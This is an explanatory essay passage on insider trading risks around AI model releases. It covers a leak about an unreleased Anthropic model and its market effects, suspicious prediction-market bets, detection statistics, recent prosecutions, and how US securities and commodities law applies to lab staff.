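The Mythos leak is the cleanest case because the news was about an unreleased model's abilities and Anthropic hadn't chosen the date. Fortune reported on Thursday, March 26, 2026, that Anthropic had accidentally exposed draft documents about the model. They were among about 3,000 unpublished files that its website's content management system had left public, according to Sharecast News (2026). One draft blog post described a new tier of model above Opus, then the company's largest. The drafts also warned of serious cybersecurity risks.

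Cybersecurity shares fell on Friday. Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* reported losses of 5% for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks and 6% for Okta and Zscaler. AllMind AI's *Cybersecurity stocks plunge as Anthropic’s ‘Claude Mythos’ leak sparks AI fear* reported that CrowdStrike fell 7% and Okta about 3%. The outlets may have checked prices at different times of day. Tenable was down more than 13% at one point in early trading, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?* (2026). The fund's 4.5% fall summarizes the drop better than any one company's loss.

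A developer can launch a model on a quiet day or alongside other products, which makes it hard for a researcher to isolate the model's effect on prices. A leak caused by a website error avoids that problem because the developer doesn't choose the timing. Other news can still affect prices, and AllMind AI noted that investors were also worried about Iran that day. The subject wasn't entirely new to investors either, since cybersecurity shares had already fallen in February after Anthropic announced a code-scanning tool. The leaked drafts also contained Anthropic's descriptions of the model, which may have moved prices differently from a table of test results.

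Analysts disagreed about whether the news was bad for these companies. The investment bank Stephens, cited by Stocktwits, thought a model like Mythos might increase cyber threats and so give customers more reason to buy protection. When Anthropic officially announced the model, it named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive use. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that cybersecurity shares fell again. An Anthropic employee who learned of the partnerships early and bought CrowdStrike shares, reasonably expecting them to rise, could well have lost money.

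### From a price move to a profit

Someone who sold $100,000 of the cybersecurity fund short at Thursday's close and bought it back at Friday's would have made $4,500 before costs. They would have needed to know about Fortune's story to time that trade. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since February 24, but they presumably didn't know about the leak.

Suppose an employee had sold the fund short on February 24 and held the position through the end of March 27, a period of 23 trading days. With the same assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points a day, the standard deviation of the abnormal return over the whole period would be about 1.5 × √23, or 7 points, which is about twice the 3.3% gain from the leak. The employee could have been right about the model and still lost money. Knowing what a model can do is worth much more to someone who also knows when the public will find out.

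Launch schedules provide that second piece of knowledge, and many of the same people see them. An event contract on a release date is even simpler to trade on, because the buyer doesn't have to predict what investors will think of the model.

### Prices that move before a release

If insiders were trading on a large scale, prices should start to move before the news, and they sometimes do. Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields began to fall some 10 to 15 trading days before releases. They point out that some outsiders get early access, such as METR, an evaluator that received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. Trading by such testers seems unlikely to be the main explanation, since seven days is too short to explain the timing and the Treasury market is so big that a few testers' trades would hardly affect it.

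In Borri and colleagues' sample, the gap between the most and least exposed companies also began to widen before leading developers' releases. It grew by about 3.5% from five trading days before a release to ten days after. It would have grown by about 1.1% in that time at the pace of weeks without such releases. The most exposed companies tended to be recent winners, so some of the early rise may just be momentum.

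Rumors and a developer's own hints can move prices early without anyone breaking a promise. Björkegren gives the example of a prediction market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5. The price began to rise on August 3, 2025, four days before the release, but information about the model had been coming out gradually for months. A few OpenAI employees could move a market that small, but so could a few people who had read a good rumor. An investigator can't tell the two apart from the price and has to find out who placed the bets.

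## Suspicious bets, a dismissal and the first prosecutions

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what each *wallet* (an account identified by a string of characters) bought, when, and at what price. But the blockchain doesn't show who owns the wallets, and one person can own many. Analysts have searched these records for insiders and found many suspicious bets, including some on OpenAI's launches. Very few people have lost a job or faced charges over such bets, and no public case clearly involves a bet based on a capability result.

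### Bets on OpenAI's launches

Unusual Whales, a financial data company, examined bets on news about OpenAI and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets since March 2023 as suspected insider trades. They included bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5, a web browser and its video generator Sora, and on Sam Altman's job as chief executive. WIRED reported the results in February 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes them.

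The most striking bets came in the 40 hours before the browser launch, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of nearly $24,000 each. Matt Saincome, who runs Unusual Whales, thinks the clustering reveals insiders. It does look odd, but to judge how odd, one would also want to know how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome and how many appear before any well-publicized launch. The 13 wallets may also belong to far fewer than 13 people.

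Another of the suspicious bets is much weaker evidence. Two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never bet from it again. By then news outlets were reporting talks about bringing Altman back, so anyone following the story could have made the same bet.

The Information described a similar pattern in December 2025. A handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. The Information suggested only that the owners of such accounts perhaps worked at the companies they were betting on. The winners didn't need to know the exact day, since a good rumor that the model was coming before the middle of the month would have been enough.

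### How analysts flag a bet

Unusual Whales considered the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet, among other factors. Academic researchers have used similar signals and published more about their methods.

Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They looked at one wallet's trading in one market at a time, since an insider may know about one event and nothing else. They combined five signals into a score:

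- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
- its size compared with the same wallet's other bets
- its profit
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader bet in one direction

They flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. These won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million, an average of roughly $680 each.

Mitts and Ofir put that win rate more than 60 standard deviations above chance, which rules out luck. With so many pairs, however, even a small edge would rule out luck, because the standard deviation of the overall win rate would be about 0.1 percentage points if each pair were an independent coin toss. Some of the high win rate probably also comes from the method, since profit is one of the five signals.

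They call the $143 million almost certainly a lower bound, because they left out positions under $500 and can't catch people who deliberately bet small. That seems right for informed trading in general, but as an estimate of profits from *misused* information, the figure could just as well be too high. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts gave the example of traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 US election. He counts them as informed, though they worked out the answer themselves. Mitts also said that the screen doesn't establish that any particular bettor got their information improperly.

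Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a narrower pattern to list likely insiders, which Nechepurenko (2026) describes in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. An account had to open within seven days before an event, bet at least $1,000 on that event and nothing else, make at least $1,000, and stop trading once the event was over. Of 1.72 million accounts, 1,950 fit. Their median profit was $2,758, but a few big winners raised the average to about $15,000.

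The researchers needed this second method because their main test detects skill, which takes a long record to establish. The main test replays an account's history 10,000 times with the direction of its bets chosen at random, and checks whether the real profits beat nearly all of the replays. It classified three accounts that made suspicious bets on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as "lucky". US prosecutors have since charged a soldier over bets that appear to have been made from one of these accounts.

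It's also possible to look for leaks in a market's price without examining any wallets. Nechepurenko's Information Leakage Score is the share of the total price move that happened before the news:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price)

If a launch contract opens at $0.20, trades at $0.60 just before the announcement and pays $1, its score is 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.5, meaning half of the price move came before the announcement.

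The score has proved hard to use. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko could calculate it for only 88 of 12,708 markets, and only 12 of those scores held up when he slightly shifted the assumed time of the news. Many of the excluded contracts used words such as "strike" or "custody", which made it difficult to pinpoint when the event happened. Model launches may suit the method better, since a developer usually announces one at a definite minute. But public rumors raise the score just as leaks do, so a high score for a contract on GPT-5's launch wouldn't show that anyone at OpenAI had leaked information.

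Kalshi has an advantage over all of these researchers because it knows its customers' names. Robert DeNault, its head of enforcement, said in ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) that the exchange checks bettors' names against lists of campaign staff and searches employment records and social media for links to an event. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026. The increase could reflect more insiders, more customers or more scrutiny.

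Tracing money on Polymarket often leads only as far as a company that holds funds for thousands of customers. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that identifying the customer then requires a subpoena.

### Most flagged wallets may be innocent

Suppose 2% of the wallets in a market belong to insiders, and a test flags 80% of the insiders' wallets and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 wallets, the test flags 160 of the 200 that belong to insiders and 490 of the other 9,800. Only about a quarter of the 650 flagged wallets therefore belong to insiders.

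In general, if *b* is the share of insiders among all wallets (the *base rate*), *s* the share of insiders that the test flags, and *f* the share of others that it flags, then

share of flagged wallets that belong to insiders = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more insiders. If the test flagged all 200 insiders, they would still make up only 29% of the flagged wallets. If it flagged 1% of the others instead of 5%, the insiders' share would rise to 62%.

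The base rate matters just as much. If 10% of wallets belonged to insiders, the original test would be right about 64% of the time. This is a reason to take a flag on an AI launch contract more seriously than the same flag on a presidential election contract. Millions of people have an opinion about an election, but a contract on a model's release date may attract few traders, and some people at the developer know the date, so insiders may hold a larger share of the wallets.

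A second piece of evidence can greatly change the probability that a wallet belongs to an insider if it's independent of the first. Suppose an investigator also checks employment records, and this check has the same error rates as the test. A wallet flagged by both has about an 84% chance of belonging to an insider. But a new account, a large bet and no later trades aren't independent clues, because someone who joins Polymarket out of excitement about GPT-5, makes one big bet and loses interest will show all three.

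The same arithmetic makes it hard to interpret Gómez-Cram and colleagues' list of 1,950 accounts. If one honest account in a thousand fit their pattern by chance, about 1,700 of those on the list would be false alarms. If the rate were one in ten thousand, about 170 would be, and most of the accounts could belong to real insiders. As Nechepurenko points out, nobody has reported how often the method is right, so there is no good way to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

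An honest account can fit this pattern for many reasons. Nechepurenko mentions newcomers drawn in by a big news event, people who open accounts to collect promotional bonuses, bots built for a single event, and established traders who use a new account each time for privacy. Mitts and Ofir add that a bet may hedge a position held elsewhere.

Bets on AI launches can also have innocent explanations, because developers often leave public traces of a coming model. Hobbyists search the code of apps and websites for unfamiliar model names, and developers sometimes test unreleased models under code names on public leaderboards, where visitors compare answers from anonymous systems. A trader who spots a new name in an app update may reasonably bet on a launch that week. The trader knows more than most people but has broken no promise.

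Copying can explain a cluster of bets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes large traders and bots copying the positions of suspected insiders around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. If the same thing happened before OpenAI's browser launch, several of the 13 wallets could have been copying one person who had inside knowledge or made a lucky guess.

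The flags still have some value. The examples Mitts and Ofir published in March 2026 included an account called Burdensome-Mix, which had bet on Maduro's capture, and a trader who had made over $1 million betting on Google's search rankings. Within about two months, US prosecutors had brought charges over both sets of bets. But these were among the most blatant examples, so they are weak evidence about the thousands of small ones.

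### Executives' share sales

Trading by top executives is easier to trace, because US law makes them report it under their own names. Wise (2026), in *AI insiders had already cashed out $7.4 billion before stocks crashed*, counted $7.39 billion of sales in 282 filings at nine AI companies from May through October 2026. The nine were Nvidia, Oracle, Micron, Broadcom, AMD, SanDisk, CoreWeave, Arista and Astera Labs. Nvidia director Mark Stevens has sold more than $1.3 billion of shares this year, at $210 to $235 each. Nvidia closed at $181.60 on November 5, after a market-wide fall.

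The filings don't show that anyone misused information, though sales like these look terrible in hindsight. Each filing, called a Form 4, gives the date, size and price of a trade, but not what the seller knew at the time. To make a case, an investigator would need to identify a particular secret that the seller had on the day of the sale, and a Micron executive is unlikely to have had secret information about a fall across the whole market.

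Wise subtracts $179 million of tax-related sales and calls the rest, over $7.2 billion, discretionary. That remainder could still include sales under preset trading plans, which executives may have adopted months earlier. There is also no way to tell whether the full $7.39 billion is unusual without knowing how much the same people usually sell. Executives who receive much of their pay in shares sell regularly, and their sales will reach record totals when share prices are at records.

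The timing was also not as good as the headline suggests. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, sold 360,000 shares for $169 million, or about $469 each, compared with a peak of $658.52. SanDisk's chief executive, David Goeckeler, sold at $1,523 to $1,587, about a third below the year's high of $2,354.39. Both did much better than if they had sold in November, but someone with reliable secret information about where the price was going would presumably have done better still.

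None of the nine companies behind these figures is a leading developer of frontier models. The filing requirement covers only executives, directors and very large shareholders, so a researcher who runs a model's evaluations, and learns its capability results before almost anyone, can normally sell shares without filing a Form 4.

### The dismissal at OpenAI

OpenAI has fired one employee after an investigation. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff early in 2026 that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to the WIRED report that Slashdot quotes. Kayla Wood, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company's policies forbid staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

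OpenAI hasn't revealed who the employee was, what they knew, what they bet on or how much they made. Its conclusion carries more weight than an accusation, since the company could examine its own records and was willing to act on them. But it's an employer's finding rather than a court's, and the employee's side isn't public. OpenAI has released nothing that would let outsiders connect the dismissal with the 13 new wallets and the browser launch. WIRED's report doesn't mention any criminal charge.

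The employee may have thought that Polymarket, at least, would not object. Its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had praised the platform for giving people a financial incentive "to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But by late May 2026 Polymarket had rewritten its rules to bar users from trading where they might have confidential information or could influence the outcome, according to *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

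### The soldier and the raid on Caracas

The first US prosecution for insider trading on a prediction market will test the legal theory that prosecutors would probably use against an AI developer's staff, although the case doesn't involve AI. The defendant, Gannon Van Dyke, is a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces. Prosecutors allege that he helped plan and carry out the raid that captured Maduro in Caracas on January 3, 2026, and that he used what he knew to bet on it.

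According to the alleged timeline in Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026), Van Dyke signed nondisclosure agreements covering the mission as recently as December 8, 2025, and opened a Polymarket account under the name Burdensome-Mix on December 26. The account made 13 trades between December 27 and January 2, according to Nechepurenko's summary of the indictment, on questions such as whether Maduro would be out of power by the end of January. The trades totaled $33,934 and made a profit of $409,881, about 12 times the stake. Prosecutors also allege that Van Dyke withdrew the money and asked Polymarket to delete the account to hide who he was.

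Outsiders had already found these trades on the blockchain, though their totals differed. Mitts and Ofir put the account's profit at roughly $485,000, nearly a fifth more than prosecutors allege. Polymarket says it reported the trading to the authorities itself.

A grand jury indicted Van Dyke in April 2026 on five counts. Two are for stealing government secrets and for using them to enrich himself. The other three are commodities fraud, wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and making a transaction with the proceeds of crime.

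Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. The judge, Margaret Garnett, refused to dismiss the case, and jury selection began in Manhattan on December 7, 2026, so the claims about his conduct remain allegations. The case, which CNN called the first criminal prosecution of its kind, is the first only in the United States. Israeli authorities had already indicted a civilian and an army reservist for allegedly betting on Polymarket with classified military information.

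Three of the five charges may depend on whether the trades were *swaps*, a type of financial contract that federal commodities law covers. Prosecutors say they were, because the contracts paid out on events that could have financial or commercial consequences. Van Dyke's lawyers say the trades were just bets. Garnett left this question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

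The defense also makes a factual argument, which is another form of the base-rate problem. Without conceding that Van Dyke made the trades, his lawyers say the information was already public. Tension between the US and Venezuela was well known, and many people with no access to classified plans could have bet on Maduro's fall. Prosecutors answer that this bettor had helped plan the raid, which few other Polymarket users can have done, so their case doesn't rest on the pattern of trades alone.

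Van Dyke's lawyer, Mark Geragos, wanted to argue that Van Dyke had kept his agreements because he never disclosed details of the operation to anyone. Garnett ruled that the defense can't present this to jurors as an answer to insider trading, although she may revisit the matter if Van Dyke testifies. The ruling fits the idea of misappropriation, under which a person can do wrong by using a secret without telling anyone. An evaluator who signed an NDA with an AI developer and then bet on a launch date would probably do no better with the same argument.

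Van Dyke may not be a typical insider. Mitts said in the Columbia interview that Van Dyke had used a personal email address, which made him very easy to trace, and that most informed trading is difficult or impossible to detect. If so, those prosecuted will tend to be the careless ones, and their methods won't reveal much about how careful insiders operate.

### The Google engineer

The case closest to an AI lab involves Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced on May 27, 2026, in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, that they had charged him over bets on Google's "Year in Search", the company's annual list of the most popular searches.

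Polymarket listed contracts on who would be the most searched person of 2025 and who would make the top five. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo looked up the answers in an internal tool with a banner reading "Google Confidential", then bet through an account called AlphaRaccoon. The account risked about $2.75 million from October 15 to December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million after Google published the list.

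The alleged bets changed as the data did. Grantham-Philips reported that Spagnuolo first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar to finish at the top, then placed new bets when Google's internal figures showed the singer D4vd in the lead. An outsider might also have changed their mind in November, but probably not each time a private dataset changed. According to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), the complaint relies heavily on this pattern of looking up data and then trading. Only Google could supply evidence of the lookups, so investigators can use an employer's access logs to settle questions that they can't settle from a blockchain.

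Debevoise also describes alleged attempts at concealment. After the contracts paid out, the account moved about $5 million in a digital currency to another wallet, and some of the money later went to a service that promises privacy. When people online began to speculate that AlphaRaccoon worked at Google, that name disappeared from the account.

Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Their fraud theory depends on the search data being valuable to Google, so they allege that its coordinated release brings the company publicity and advertising. This argument would apply at least as well to a model launch date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued him on the same day and is seeking penalties, a trading ban and the return of his profits.

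Google put Spagnuolo on leave and called the use of its confidential information for betting a serious breach of its policies. Later, when his lawyers discussed possible defenses in court, Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* described him as a former Google engineer. On September 2 his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). That motion is the latest public step in the case, and the charges remain allegations.

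The commodities charge in Spagnuolo's case, like Van Dyke's, treats Polymarket contracts as swaps. A verdict in Van Dyke's trial won't bind the judge in Spagnuolo's case, but lawyers on both sides will surely study it. Spagnuolo's case also raises the question of how far US law reaches when the trader and the market are abroad.

Google said the search data was available through a tool that all its employees could use. Secrecy banners and signed policies did not reduce the number of people who could see the data. If a developer posts its evaluation results on an internal page that every employee can open, every employee is a potential insider, even if only a few work on the model.

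### The Robinhood engineers

In September 2026, federal prosecutors charged two former engineers at the brokerage Robinhood, Hefu Chai and Huaisong Xiang, with commodities fraud and wire fraud. The Block's *DOJ charges Robinhood former engineers with front-running crypto listings on Hyperliquid* (2026) reports that they allegedly learned which cryptocurrencies Robinhood was about to list. A listing makes a cryptocurrency easy for many more people to buy, so its price often rises on the announcement. Prosecutors say the two repeatedly took positions before these announcements in 2025 and 2026 and each made more than $50,000.

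They allegedly traded on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, using *perpetual futures*. These contracts track the price of a token and have no expiry date, so a trader can profit from a rise without owning the token. Robinhood says it investigated immediately and reported the matter to law enforcement and regulators. No court has yet tested the prosecutors' allegations in this case or in Spagnuolo's.

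In one way, this case is the closest parallel to misuse of a capability result, though it doesn't involve a prediction market. The engineers allegedly used their employer's plans to trade something their employer hadn't issued, just as someone testing a model might trade a software company's shares. High pay may not deter this kind of trading, since prosecutors believe these two well-paid engineers risked their careers for $50,000.

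### The missing kind of case

The alleged secrets in the three prosecutions are a military operation, a list of popular searches and a schedule of cryptocurrency listings. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the employee knew, so it could have been a capability result. But the OpenAI-related bets that analysts have flagged mostly concern launch dates, so a launch date seems more likely.

Bets on launch dates would naturally come first, since someone who knows a date can bet on it directly, without guessing how share prices will react. Polymarket has also listed contracts on capability results, such as which company's model will lead a public leaderboard at the end of a month. Anyone who has seen an unreleased model's scores has a clear advantage in those markets.

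People could be trading on capability results without any cases having emerged. Nearly everything outsiders know about suspicious bets comes from Polymarket, because its records are public. A bet of $309,486 stands out there, but a trade of that size in a large software company's shares would be too small a part of the day's trading to notice. The broker would hold the record of who placed the order, and a regulator would need a reason to ask for it.

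## What trading law and company policies cover for lab staff and investors

Under US law, people can trade on better information than the other side has, as long as they don't deceive anyone. A trader who stays silent deceives someone only if they owed that person or company a duty. So whether someone who has seen an unreleased model's results can legally trade on them depends on whom they work for, what they have signed and what they trade.

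Suppose a researcher at Anthropic learns that the next model is far better than expected at finding software flaws and will launch in three weeks. The researcher could buy Anthropic shares, sell a software company's shares short, or buy an event contract on the launch date. If the model had also found a weakness in the cryptography behind bitcoin, the researcher could also short bitcoin. The first trade is plainly illegal, but it is harder to say whether the other three are.

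### Whose trust the trader breaks

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans deceptive devices in connection with buying or selling a security, and the SEC enforces it through Rule 10b-5. The courts worked out most of how these rules apply to insiders case by case.

The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* summarizes the *classical theory*, under which company insiders break the law when they use confidential information to trade the company's securities. Insiders owe a duty to the company's shareholders, who may be on the other side of the trade, so they must either disclose what they know or not trade.

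The classical theory of insider trading doesn't cover outsiders. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), a worker at a printing firm figured out the names of takeover targets from the documents he was printing and bought their shares. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold to him. On that reasoning alone, an Anthropic researcher could legally short software companies based on what they know about an unreleased model.

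The Court closed much of this gap in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) by endorsing the misappropriation theory. James O'Hagan was a partner at a law firm whose client was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he had deceived his own firm and its client by secretly trading on information they had trusted him with.

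Under the misappropriation theory, the wrong is deceiving the source of the information. The Court therefore accepted that a person who tells the source about a planned trade doesn't violate Section 10(b), though they may breach some other duty. A company also can't misappropriate its own secret, so the theory wouldn't apply if Anthropic shorted a software company's shares before launching a model that would hurt that company. A developer could probably let an affiliated hedge fund do the same, as long as it agreed to share the results. This may be the largest gap in the US rules, because the developer learns a capability result first and can usually trade in larger amounts than any employee.

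Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a person trades "on the basis of" information if they were aware of it when they traded, unless they had committed to the trade before learning it. An employee who had the information therefore can't defend a sale by saying they would have sold anyway. Breaking these rules can lead to prison, and a court can also impose a civil penalty of up to three times the profit.

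### Passing the secret to someone else

The main case on tipping is *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). In 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company was committing massive fraud. Dirks investigated and told his clients, some of whom sold their shares. The Supreme Court held that a tip is illegal only if the tipper breaches a duty in order to benefit personally, and that the person who trades is liable only if they know or should know about the breach. It ruled for Dirks because his source had wanted to expose the fraud.

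The benefit needn't be money. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Court held that giving inside information to a relative who trades on it is enough, because it is equivalent to trading on the information and giving the relative the profits. If the Anthropic researcher tells a brother about the launch so that he can buy shares, both can be held liable. But if the researcher tells a reporter about a dangerous test result out of concern for the public, a reader who sells shares after seeing the article has probably done nothing illegal.

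People who accidentally overhear confidential information are usually free to trade on it. In 1984 a federal court cleared Barry Switzer, a football coach who had bought shares after overhearing an executive talk to his wife at a track meet. A stranger who overhears two OpenAI engineers in a San Francisco café is in much the same position. The engineers' families are in a different position because SEC Rule 10b5-2 presumes a duty of trust between spouses, parents and children, and siblings. The rule can also cover housemates who habitually share confidences.

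### When a capability result is material

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as altering the "total mix" of what is known about a company. This standard is hard to apply to an event that may never happen, such as a launch the developer might cancel. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks, the Supreme Court weighed the probability of the event against its likely size, a test it took from the litigation over Texas Gulf Sulphur's ore discovery.

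Suppose the researcher learns that there is a 30% chance of a release this month that would raise Anthropic's share price by 10%. If the price wouldn't otherwise change, the expected effect is

0.30 × 10% = 3%.

For a company worth $2 trillion, that is $60 billion, and a court would very likely call the information material.

What the researcher can expect to gain depends on what investors already believe. If they put the chance of a release at 10%, the share price already includes a gain of 1%, and knowing the true chance is worth only the remaining 2%. In general, the advantage is

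(*q* − *p*) × *m*,

where *q* is the chance given the secret, *p* is the chance investors already assume, and *m* is the size of the price move. If rumors have already brought investors to 30%, the secret is worth nothing, however important the release is.

The Court set no minimum percentage. The average release of a leading model seems to have moved the most exposed shares by about 1%, so a 30% chance of an ordinary release implies an expected move of only 0.3%, which a defense lawyer could reasonably call immaterial. But cybersecurity shares fell after the leak about Claude Mythos Preview, and prosecutors could point to that fall if someone later traded those shares on a similar result. The Court also accepted in *Basic* that insiders' own trading can be a sign that information is material, so an engineer who invests a year's salary on the basis of a test result will have trouble arguing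 that the result was immaterial.

### The employer's own shares

If an Anthropic researcher buys the company's shares knowing that a strong launch is coming, that is a clear case of classical insider trading. The researcher is an employee, the shares are a security, and the other party to the trade is a shareholder or is about to become one.

The same rule covers an xAI engineer who trades SpaceX shares and a Google DeepMind researcher who trades Alphabet shares. Materiality would be harder to prove here, because one model matters less to a company that also launches rockets or sells advertising. The rule also covers shares in private companies, so it applies to an OpenAI employee who sells shares to an outside buyer while hiding a serious failure in the next model.

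### Another company's shares

Shadow trading means using confidential information from one company to trade the shares of another company that the information affects. The SEC has brought one case on this theory, against Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. *Shadow trading* (Golemac, Nguyen and Li, 2025) describes the case as the first of its kind.

Panuwat learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. He immediately bought options on Incyte, another mid-sized drug company, because he expected the news to raise the value of similar companies. When Medivation announced the deal, its shares rose 20% and Incyte's rose 8%, which doubled the value of his options. In April 2024 a jury found him liable. The judge ordered him to pay $321,197.40, which was three times his profit and the legal maximum, according to the law firm Freshfields. The judge declined to bar him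 from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

Panuwat's duty came mostly from the wording of Medivation's insider trading policy. It banned employees from using inside information to trade the securities of "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argued that the list was complete and that Incyte fit none of its categories, since the two companies made different drugs for different cancers. The trial court held that the word "including" made the list a set of examples.

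Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on June 11, 2026. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that one judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and thought the wording clearly favored Panuwat. Another said that any evidence that the two companies competed might be enough to uphold the verdict. Akin expects Panuwat to get a new trial at best. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s ‘Shadow Trading’ Case May Hinge on Company Policy Language* (2026) also described the judges as divided. Law360's running coverage, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*, ends with the June hearing, and no ruling had emerged by early December. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so the decision will bind the federal courts where most of their staff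 live.

A policy worded like Medivation's would cover an Anthropic researcher who traded shares in AMD, a chip supplier. It would arguably cover shares in a software company whose product Claude can replace, because that company could count as a competitor. It might not cover shares in a staffing agency or an insurer that the new model would hurt, since neither is a competitor, supplier, customer or partner. In such cases, the SEC can also argue that staff may not use confidential information entrusted to them by their employer for their own benefit, whatever the policy's wording. The judges asked which should prevail if that duty and the policy conflict, and the SEC's lawyer preferred not to answer.

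The strength of the SEC's case would also depend on what the researcher learned. If they shorted a company after learning that the model had found a serious flaw in that company's product, the secret would be directly about the company whose shares they traded. The case would be more like O'Hagan's than Panuwat's, and much easier for the SEC to make. A general result, such as a large improvement in accounting skills, is closer to Panuwat's situation, because someone has to infer which companies it will hurt.

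Critics think the SEC has gone too far. J.W. Verret and Gregory Lawrence, cited in The Regulatory Review, argue that the SEC's theory will discourage insiders from trading anything in their industry and so make prices less accurate. Kayla Kershen objects that the same trade can be legal for one company's employee and illegal for another's, depending on the wording of their companies' policies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups urged the court not to discourage useful trading by investment funds, in a brief described on the Chamber's page *SEC v. Panuwat* (2025).

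The first objection is stronger for AI developers than for drug companies. An executive at Medivation could easily avoid a few dozen biotech shares, but a model that does office work could affect most of the stock market. A developer that banned its staff from trading any share its models might affect would leave them little to invest in besides broad index funds. That restriction may be acceptable for people who see unreleased results, but it's a lot to ask of staff who don't, such as an office manager.

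### An event contract

Rule 10b-5 covers only securities, and most event contracts probably aren't securities, so the relevant law is the Commodity Exchange Act. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress added section 6(c)(1), which bans deceptive devices in connection with swaps, futures and sales of commodities. The CFTC implemented the ban through Rule 180.1, which took effect in August 2011. In *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011), the agency said it had modeled the rule on Rule 10b-5 and would be "guided, but not controlled" by court decisions on securities.

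Congress kept one important difference by barring the CFTC from making traders disclose nonpublic information that could affect the price, except where silence would make something they had said misleading. Commodity businesses have always traded on what they know about their own crops, stocks and plans. The classical theory therefore has little role here, and the government usually has to show misappropriation. *How to Stay Ahead of the Risk That Your Insiders Could Trade* (Bandy, Fox and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the Act doesn't stop a company from trading on its own secrets.

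The Anthropic researcher has broken Rule 180.1 if the launch contract is a swap and the trade breached a duty to Anthropic. The soldier on trial over the Maduro bets disputes that his contracts were swaps. A swap pays out on an event with potential financial or commercial consequences. A model launch fits that definition much better than a president's fall from power, since it is a commercial event and sometimes moves share prices. There is also little doubt that the secret information was material, since it is what the contract pays out on.

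The maximum fine can be higher under the Commodity Exchange Act than under securities law. An employee who stakes $5,000 on a launch date and collects $25,000 makes a profit of $20,000. Under securities law, the civil penalty for the same profit could be at most $60,000. The Act allows a fine of triple the gain or a fixed sum, whichever is larger. The fixed sum was $140,000 in 2011 and has since risen with inflation adjustments. For manipulation, the fixed sum was $1 million.

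On February 25, 2026, the CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory stating that the agency has full authority over illegal trading on prediction markets, including misappropriating confidential information in breach of a duty of trust. The advisory followed two disciplinary cases at Kalshi (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory*). One involved a political candidate who had traded on his own candidacy, and the other an editor for a YouTube channel who had traded on what its videos would contain. According to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*, no US-regulated exchange had previously disciplined a user over alleged manipulation of an event contract.

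The advisory created no new law. Morrison Foerster's *Prediction Markets and the Law of Insider Trading* cautions that the CFTC has not enforced these rules aggressively and has fewer resources than the SEC or the Justice Department. The charges brought later in 2026 against the soldier and the Google engineer suggest that enforcement is becoming more aggressive.

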